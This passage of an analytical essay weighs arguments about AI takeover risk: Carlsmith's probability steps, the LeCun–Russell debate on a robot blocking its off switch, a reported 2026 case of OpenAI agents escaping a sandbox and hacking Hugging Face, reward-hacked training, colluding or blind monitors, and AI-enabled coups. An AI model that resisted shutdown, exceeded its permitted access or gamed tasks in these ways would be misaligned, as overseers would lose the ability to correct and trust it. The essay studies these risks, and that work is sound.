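| People lose control for good | 40% |
| All five | 5.4% |

Carlsmith's sixth step was that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. He gave this a 95 percent chance, which brought his total to about 5 percent. In 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent. The first five steps are enough for a takeover, and their combined probability is about 540,000 times Ng's figure.

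Most of that gap comes from the later steps. Carlsmith's first four steps, which end with AI systems grabbing power, multiply to about 13.5 percent. Ng puts the chance of a system going rogue at 0.1 percent, which is lower by a factor of 135. Carlsmith then gives a 40 percent chance that nobody stops it, while Ng gives 0.01 percent, a factor of 4,000. Part of this second difference arises because Ng's estimate requires the machine to kill everybody and Carlsmith's doesn't. But they also seem to disagree more about whether people could stop a rogue system than about whether one will exist.

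Carlsmith's percentages are judgments too, because nobody has data on how often very capable machines escape control. Anyone who leaves some doubt at every step can get a small number by listing enough steps. Carlsmith argues for each of his steps at length, whereas Ng offered an illustration.

### Does intelligence bring a wish for power?

LeCun's best-known argument against takeover is an objection to the third premise. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made it in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argue that people expect clever machines to seek power because intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors to dominate others. In their view, intelligence itself does not create a desire to dominate, any more than horns do. They add that animals got their survival instinct from evolution, and that AI systems, which did not evolve, can be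 intelligent without one.

Zador and LeCun conclude from the behavior of other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

This argument works well against films in which a computer wakes up and decides to rule, but poorly against Bengio and Russell, who do not think AI needs such an urge to take over. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, tells the Senate that the danger is an AI's competence, rather than consciousness as in films. A chess player facing a stronger opponent has the same problem. He adds that LLMs learn by imitating people and "may absorb all-too-human goals in the process". An LLM could therefore pick up drives that evolved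 in the people who wrote its training data, even though it did not evolve itself.

Russell gave his main reply in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as staying switched on. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. However small the chance of being switched off, the robot does best by pressing the button, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

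LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world. He wrote that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. He argued that engineers would simply add a penalty for harming people to the objective.

A small calculation shows what each of them gets right. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for delivering coffee, and there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch it off. The engineers then follow LeCun's advice and take away 1,000 points for harming anyone:

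| What the robot does | Expected points for coffee alone | With LeCun's safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 99 | 99 |
| Disables the person | 100 | −900 |
| Blocks its off switch without hurting anyone | 100 | 100 |

Russell is right that a robot rewarded only for coffee has reason to disable the person who could switch it off, though LeCun is right that a penalty for doing so removes that reason. But with the penalty, the robot does best by blocking its off switch. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around the switch instead of killing anybody. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

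Engineers could penalize blocking the switch as well, but the robot might find another way to keep running. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such exceptions to write down in advance. LeCun replied that developers don't have to foresee them all as long as they can add new terms to the objective when problems appear, much as legislators pass new laws to deal with badly behaved companies. He expects this to be easier with machines because engineers can edit their objectives directly, whereas laws and education can only influence people from outside.

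That works as long as the machine lets people edit it. A robot designed to earn points under its present rules may lose points if someone changes them, so it has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent people from switching it off. LeCun noted that the reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. This is true of errands, but a job like keeping a company profitable never ends, and businesses would pay far more for a machine that can do that.

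Both men used Facebook as an example. LeCun, who worked there, said it showed that people can correct a bad objective, because the company had stopped maximizing clicks years earlier and had later stopped maximizing time spent in the app. Russell said it proved his point, because a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both were right, and Facebook could correct its software because the software could not resist.

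Bengio, who moderated, thought the central disagreement was over whether people could handle misaligned goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success but Russell would not. Bengio was fairly hopeful at the time and said such machines were "not for tomorrow". But by December 2023 he was telling the Senate that the technology to align powerful AI reliably did not yet exist.

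The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as turntrout in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complains that nobody in the exchange saw that they should have been debating how likely a machine is to do best by seeking power, or to learn to seek it. Suppose a machine could have any of ten goals, all equally likely, and it can achieve nine of them only while it is running. Then there is a nine in ten chance that it has reason to stay on. LeCun can object that developers choose goals they hope will serve people, rather than choosing at random. The probability then depends on how well training instills those goals.

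### Objectives within guardrails

LeCun has since developed a design that he calls objective-driven AI, which is meant to make such training less of a gamble. A world model, the part of the system that understands its surroundings, predicts what would happen if the system took various actions. A planner then picks the actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = distance from the goal + penalties for crossing guardrails

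A household robot built this way would reject a quick route to the kitchen if its world model predicted that the robot would knock over a child. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that world models would bring the next breakthrough in AI, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026).

LeCun's design is a real answer to the second premise. Russell complains that nobody knows what objectives an LLM has. In LeCun's design, engineers would write down the objective, or at least the part that trains it, and they could inspect a plan before the system acted on it. By contrast, an LLM's good behavior is a tendency it picked up in training, and the right prompt can sometimes get around it.

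The hard part is writing a guardrail that recognizes harm. Engineers can measure the distance between a robot and a child, but they have no formula for identifying when a system is deceiving a customer or undermining an election. The system would have to learn from examples what counts as harm. LeCun suggested in 2019 that a second AI could judge this. He compared it to a method in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real photographs.

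Bengio, who helped invent that method, answered that the judges in such systems tend to be biased. If the judge stops learning, the first network settles on a narrow kind of output that satisfies it. A planner could exploit a guardrail in the same way. It searches through huge numbers of plans for the one that scores best, so if the guardrail mistakes even a few harmful plans for harmless ones, the planner is likely to find them. LeCun could reply that the judge should keep learning from its mistakes, which is sensible as long as people notice those mistakes and survive them.

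Frontier companies are building agents on top of LLMs, which LeCun considers a dead end, instead of using his design. If he is wrong about LLMs, the first very capable machines will not have his guardrails. Everyone has more time if he is right, but somebody still has to get the guardrails to work, and he has conceded that this problem is unsolved.

### As safe as a jet?

LeCun also expects AI to become safe the way aircraft did. He acknowledged in 2019 that there would be mistakes, as there were with early jetliners, which lost their wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts. In Seoul, 박 reports, he said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman machine cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

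Aviation is a good example of a frightening technology that people made safe by studying crashes. Investigators find the faulty part, the manufacturer redesigns it, and regulators can ground every similar aircraft in the meantime. This works because even a terrible crash leaves plenty of people alive to investigate it. Also, unlike a faulty wing, a misaligned AI system that understood its situation might behave better while being inspected.

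The comparison also supports stricter rules than LeCun usually wants. Aviation authorities don't let an airline carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the manufacturer has shown it is safe. Russell wants the same for AI and names aviation as a model. Bengio compares AI to new drugs, whose makers have to prove them safe. LeCun made proper safety standards a condition of his claim, but he campaigned against SB 1047, which would have imposed some.

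His point about gradual progress is stronger. If AI improves in small steps, small failures should come before large ones, and developers can learn from them if they heed the warnings. But gradual progress doesn't rule out Bengio's gradual handover.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The July 2026 incident is the best test so far of LeCun's confidence in engineering. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had loosened the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. They got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them do better on OpenAI's evaluation.

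LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. Other experts partly agree. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety contractor for OpenAI, who calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure". The sandbox in this case was connected to a service for downloading software, whereas the nuclear plant systems Khlaaf used to audit often have no physical connection to the internet.

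*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports two views on whether the agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says they had not, because they did what they were asked and found a way to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, does not think the agents had malicious goals. But he says "solve this task" had turned into something OpenAI clearly never intended, and that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do it.

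OpenAI has moved toward Hobbhahn's view. It first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The company also found a possible cause in its own training, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). During one training run, agents increasingly looked for security holes around them when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. Some were rewarded after using these methods, including one that copied a task's answer from a program it was not supposed to read.

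This bears mainly on the second premise. Bengio had warned that developers who reward good results cannot check which goals they instill. OpenAI was trying to teach its agents to solve problems and may also have taught them to break in wherever the solution was kept. LeCun's reading does not refute this. An agent that does exactly what someone asked and ends up breaking into another company illustrates the same problem as Russell's coffee robot. Russell calls it the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

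The incident also bears on the third premise, though less strongly. The agents' task did not call for power as an end in itself, but they gained access to computers they had no right to use because it helped with the task. Bengio and Russell expect the problem to begin this way.

The break-in by an OpenAI model during testing counts against LeCun's argument about competence. In 2019 he thought only ridiculously stupid people would build powerful machines without proper safeguards. By 2026 he said that some of the best-funded labs in the world had built horribly designed machines. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, weeks before the break-in became public, and staff on call decided the test could continue. Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. An OpenAI safety researcher also thinks the labs understand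 too little about cybersecurity, but he gives this as a main reason to expect AI to cause great harm.

LeCun could still say that companies learn from embarrassment, and OpenAI did delay a model and review its safety practices. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that although the company always tries to patch the holes through which models escape, "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Engineers have to find the holes before the models do, which gets harder as the models get better at finding them.

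The incident was far from a takeover. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test, not lasting control of anything. OpenAI had deliberately removed some of their restraints, the known damage was limited, and people regained control. The incident also can't show how common such behavior is, or how a much more capable system would behave.

### Which premises survive?

LeCun accepts the first premise, and Ng disputes only the date. LeCun answers the second with a serious proposal for giving machines the right goals, but nobody has shown that it works for very capable machines. The events of 2026 show that the methods OpenAI uses today do not reliably prevent misalignment. Ng's claim that AI already knows what people want is much weaker than LeCun's proposal.

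LeCun's argument about the urge to dominate doesn't address the third premise, which assumes no such urge. His argument for safeguards does, but in the coffee example a safeguard against one bad action left the robot with reason to take another. Neither he nor Ng has explained how to make a capable machine accept correction that interferes with its task.

LeCun points out that intelligence doesn't make a machine invulnerable, since a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He is right about a machine in a single place, but Bengio expects a rogue system to copy itself to many computers. LeCun also thinks an AI built only to stop a rogue one would always win if it had similar computing power, so his case depends partly on what rival systems would do.

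Neither man has much of an answer to people who would willingly give control to AI. LeCun wrote in 2019 that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Bengio told the Senate that some AI researchers have publicly said they would like AI to replace humanity, and he thinks acting on that wish should be a crime. Guardrails do not protect anyone from a developer who deliberately leaves them out, and they help little if companies and governments willingly hand their decisions to machines that break no rules.

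## Would many competing AI systems prevent a takeover?

LeCun also argues that spreading AI widely would guard against both takeover and monopoly. He reasons that if thousands of organizations run capable AI, no company can control what everybody reads, and many other systems can stop one that goes rogue. If he is wrong about takeover, spreading AI might weaken monopolies while making a takeover more likely, and people who fear both would have to choose which risk to reduce.

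### Good AI against bad AI

In January 2024 an interviewer for TIME asked LeCun what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate others gave an AI that goal. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," he answered. He said smarter, well-behaved systems would take down the bad one, much as police and armies deal with violent people. He wanted to make AI as open as possible so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind".

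LeCun gave an example that March, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. If the Russian government built an AI to sway American voters, he said, it would never reach them because it would first have to get past their AI assistants. An assistant at least as smart as the attacker would recognize the message as spam and hide it. Fridman asked whether AI might be like the atomic bomb, where it mattered a great deal who got it first. LeCun said no, because AI improves continuously and news of a breakthrough spreads quickly. By his account, others reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months.

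Gizmodo asked him about a trading program that buys up food and then destroys the rest of the world's supply. He replied that society already has "checks and balances" to keep evil from gaining unlimited power, and that rules would restrain AI as they restrain companies.

LeCun's belief that a specialist AI would beat a rogue one draws on existing machines. In a Facebook post quoted by Muehlhauser, which he labeled as not really serious, LeCun pointed out that engineers already build machines with superhuman intelligence in very narrow domains, and mentioned a $30 toy. A specialist probably would win a contest with fixed rules, but a rogue system can avoid such a contest by hiding on computers that the specialist can't search, or by behaving well until it is too late to stop.

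Other defenders of openness have made the same argument, including Altman, whom LeCun later accused of seeking regulatory capture. When Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said the best protection against someone who abused AI was to give it to as many people as possible. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg added that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check.

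Zuckerberg's version is better than LeCun's because it gives a reason why the good side would win. TIME's interviewer had objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere, and that he considered guns a much bigger danger to them than AI. That does little to help his comparison, because police can keep order among armed citizens only by being better armed and better organized than almost anyone they meet.

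For AI, the equivalent advantage is computing power, and five American companies hold most of it. If good AI beats bad AI by having more computing power, the public's safety depends on the kind of companies LeCun does not want it to depend on.

### How much do extra watchers help?

Extra watchers help enormously if they make different mistakes. As an illustration, suppose five AI systems watch for a rogue one, and each misses it 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is:

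0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 percent

Five mediocre watchers would therefore do much better than a single excellent one that misses 5 percent. But now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all five share a flaw that hides this particular system from them:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.0024) ≈ 0.102, or about 10 percent

The chance of missing the rogue system has risen about fortyfold. Adding a hundred more watchers with the same flaw would not bring that chance below 10 percent.

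AI systems pick up traits from one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were enough to make Meta's Llama 3.1 405B behave like Sydney.

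Sydney shows how a flaw can spread between competitors that train on the same internet text, though it did little harm, and a personality that users can call up on purpose is different from a blind spot. Competitors also copy one another's methods, which may be why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all hacked real systems during testing.

LeCun's Project Tapestry could add to this problem, because every participant starts from the same base model. An assistant in Delhi and another in Hanoi might disagree about politics and still share a hidden flaw. LeCun needs assistants with different opinions to support democracy, but to prevent a takeover he needs assistants that fail in different ways. His work at AMI Labs may be more useful for that, since a monitoring system built around a world model would probably miss different things than an LLM would.

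AI systems that monitor others might also notice a rogue system and not report it. Bengio now warns that models trained on human writing may learn "peer-preservation", a tendency to protect other AI systems from shutdown. AI systems could also cooperate out of self-interest. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory. Their rivalry did not protect Africans, who had no say in the agreement. AI systems with conflicting goals might likewise prefer a deal with each other to a fight, and people would be safe only if they still had enough power to be part of the deal.

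Such deals would not be easy to make, because each system would have to trust the others and developers can make silence risky. Developers can stage sabotage and see which watchers report it. A watcher that can't tell staged sabotage from real sabotage has good reason to report both. This method becomes less effective as models get better at recognizing tests.

### One careless actor among 200

Even honest and varied watchers may act too late if the technology favors the attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but fortunately a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear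 explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Nick Bostrom thinks that if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, many cities would have been destroyed, because in a large enough population somebody will do almost anything. He calls the people who would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, no authority can reliably make governments cooperate, and people have widely different motives. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's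 economic output for over a decade.

Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. It does not require most people to be wicked or careless. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that 200 organizations can each build a dangerous AI system, and each has a 1 percent chance of releasing one. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

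1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 percent

If every organization became twice as careful, the figure would still be 63 percent.

But LeCun expects other systems to catch a dangerous release before it leads to a takeover. The next table combines the two illustrations, assuming that watchers can stop any dangerous system they notice and that any shared flaw has a 10 percent chance of hiding each dangerous system.

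| Who builds AI and who watches | Chance that a dangerous system gets out and nobody stops it |
|---|---|
| One developer, no watchers | 1% |
| 200 developers, no watchers | 87% |
| 200 developers, five watchers with independent flaws | 0.5% |
| 200 developers, five watchers that may share a flaw | 18% |
| One developer, five watchers that may share a flaw | 0.1% |

On these invented numbers, LeCun is right if the watchers are independent, since a world with 200 developers is then safer than one with a single unchecked developer. If the watchers might share a flaw, the world with 200 developers is 18 times as dangerous as the one with a single developer. The safest arrangement on these numbers has few developers and many watchers, but LeCun's argument treats the two groups as the same.

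The assumption that watchers can stop whatever they notice favors LeCun's argument. It may hold for propaganda, which an assistant can filter out. It holds less well for cyberattacks, where defenders have been slow to install patches, and it could fail completely for an engineered virus. Bostrom points out that some protective technologies may be much harder to develop than the destructive ones they guard against. In that case, speeding up everyone's progress, as LeCun recommends, doesn't keep the good side ahead.

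LeCun told Fridman that a countermeasure has followed every advance in history. He also said that the printing press contributed to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, but that almost nobody today would call its overall effect negative. He is probably right about printing, but Europe had 200 years to adjust because printed works could not destroy a city.

### The trouble with a single guardian

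Bostrom's remedies are alarming too. One is policing good enough to stop nearly anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction. He imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings for suspicious behavior, which human officers would then investigate. The system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. The other remedy is a global authority strong enough to make governments cooperate.

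Bostrom does not claim that these measures are worth their dangers. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a bad enough ideology or interest group captured it, people might never be able to try an alternative.

LeCun could say the same about a monopoly on powerful AI. If the only developer gets its system's goals wrong, nobody else has a comparable system to use against it. The lone developer in the table looks fairly safe only because the illustration uses a 1 percent chance of failure. At 20 percent, it would be more dangerous than 200 developers whose watchers may share a flaw. Nobody knows the real figure, and a developer without competitors might have less reason to find out.

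This is the best argument for having several developers, but it does not show that there should be hundreds or that everyone should have the weights. Each extra developer adds another chance of a dangerous release and, after the first few, may add little variety among the watchers.

### Competition that rewards handing over control

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system does what its owner asks. They call this gradual disempowerment, and unlike the dangers discussed so far, it doesn't require a system to break the rules. Competition drives this process, which is a detailed version of the slow handover that Bengio described to the Senate.

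The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers. About 60 percent of America's economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want, and people will have less power to insist on it.

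Nobody has to plan this. A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. A country that keeps people in charge of its army or economy may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues quote the conclusion of a study of states under competitive pressure: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". In this scenario, adding competitors increases the pressure, whereas LeCun expects it to make AI safer.

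He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that everyone would be "the boss of a staff of super smart virtual people", and that this should not feel any more threatening than managing clever employees, which he said he had plenty of experience doing. But competing firms can save money by doing without human managers who are slower than their AI staff and understand less of the work.

Kulveit and colleagues respond to LeCun's point about checks and balances by arguing that one institution's influence over another can spread harm as well as prevent it. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape the law and public attitudes. Solving the problem in one place can also move it somewhere else. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. People could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.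 Governments funded by oil revenue already need their citizens' cooperation less than those funded by taxes.

The argument is weak in its treatment of politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Yet in the early stages, when people had the most power to object, they would still have votes, unions and courts. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that holds back alone will lose ground to the others. That is plausible, but countries sometimes give up profitable technology for a long time. European governments, for example, have restricted genetically modified crops for decades without economic collapse.

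Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that faithfully represent each person's interests and can keep up with faster competitors, which is close to LeCun's idea of a personal assistant. But they think that aligning individual systems won't be enough. They also want measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on revenue from AI, though they warn that companies would have a strong incentive to evade them. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

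### How a few people could seize power

People who take AI takeover seriously also worry about concentrated power, sometimes about more extreme forms of it than LeCun does. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought explain how a small group could use AI to take over a country.

Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many people to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back from using force, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and that those people can refuse an order. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might obey orders that people would refuse.

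Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup and propose safeguards against each:

| Route | How it could work | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only that leader | Require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and divide control of military AI among several people |
| Secret loyalty | Insiders train a model to serve them while it seems to serve everyone, and the government and army then adopt it | Let outsiders audit models and their training, and protect the training process from tampering |
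| Exclusive access | A few people in a company or government keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and strategy | Record how insiders use the model, and give several independent institutions access to similar abilities |

Secret loyalty is especially worrying because it could outlast the people who created it. A model that helps build its successors might pass the loyalty on to them. Nobody has shown that a company has built a secret loyalty into a frontier model, but Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 relied on a similar ability.

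A coup is different from an AI takeover, but it could lead to one. A plotter who puts AI in control of an army has to trust it completely. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotter has already done the hardest part of a takeover for it. Better alignment would reduce that danger, but it could also make a coup easier, because the plotter would get an army that reliably obeys. It would therefore still matter who owns the AI, even if engineers learned to make it do exactly what its owner wants.

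Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree with LeCun that nobody should have sole control of the most capable AI. But they would share it among a limited set of institutions that can check one another, rather than let anyone download it.

### A test case: inspectors inside the labs

One proposal in Amodei's November plan, to put outside evaluators inside frontier companies, could address both dangers. Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to admit three teams of inspectors. A federal agency would choose one, Congress another, and a group of allied governments the third. They would test each model before the company used it internally, and they could examine its training records and the logs of what employees asked it to do.

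Many of the same tests would serve both purposes, because a model secretly loyal to a chief executive and a model with its own goals might both behave well until they had a good opportunity. Inspectors would have to look for hidden aims in either case. The logs would help them notice a few insiders using the model to plan a coup, or the model doing something nobody had asked for. Three teams with different employers and methods would be less likely to share a blind spot, and no president could control all the inspectors, which matters after the June shutdown of Fable 5.

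The proposal has a cost even here. Every team needs access to the model, and each one gives spies another way to steal it.

The two aims conflict over how many developers there should be. Inspectors can work inside six companies, or perhaps twenty, but they can't follow a published model onto every computer that runs it. Governments would have to delay or forbid the release of some weights to keep the most dangerous abilities under inspection, and that would leave more power with the companies they were inspecting. Inspection would also do little about LeCun's concern over who controls people's information diet, because a company whose models passed every test for hidden goals could still decide what a billion people read about an election.

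LeCun could accept inspections of the few most capable models and still have open weights for nearly everything else, including the national assistants he wants. The arrangement would need constant revision, because open models keep matching the most capable models of a few months earlier.
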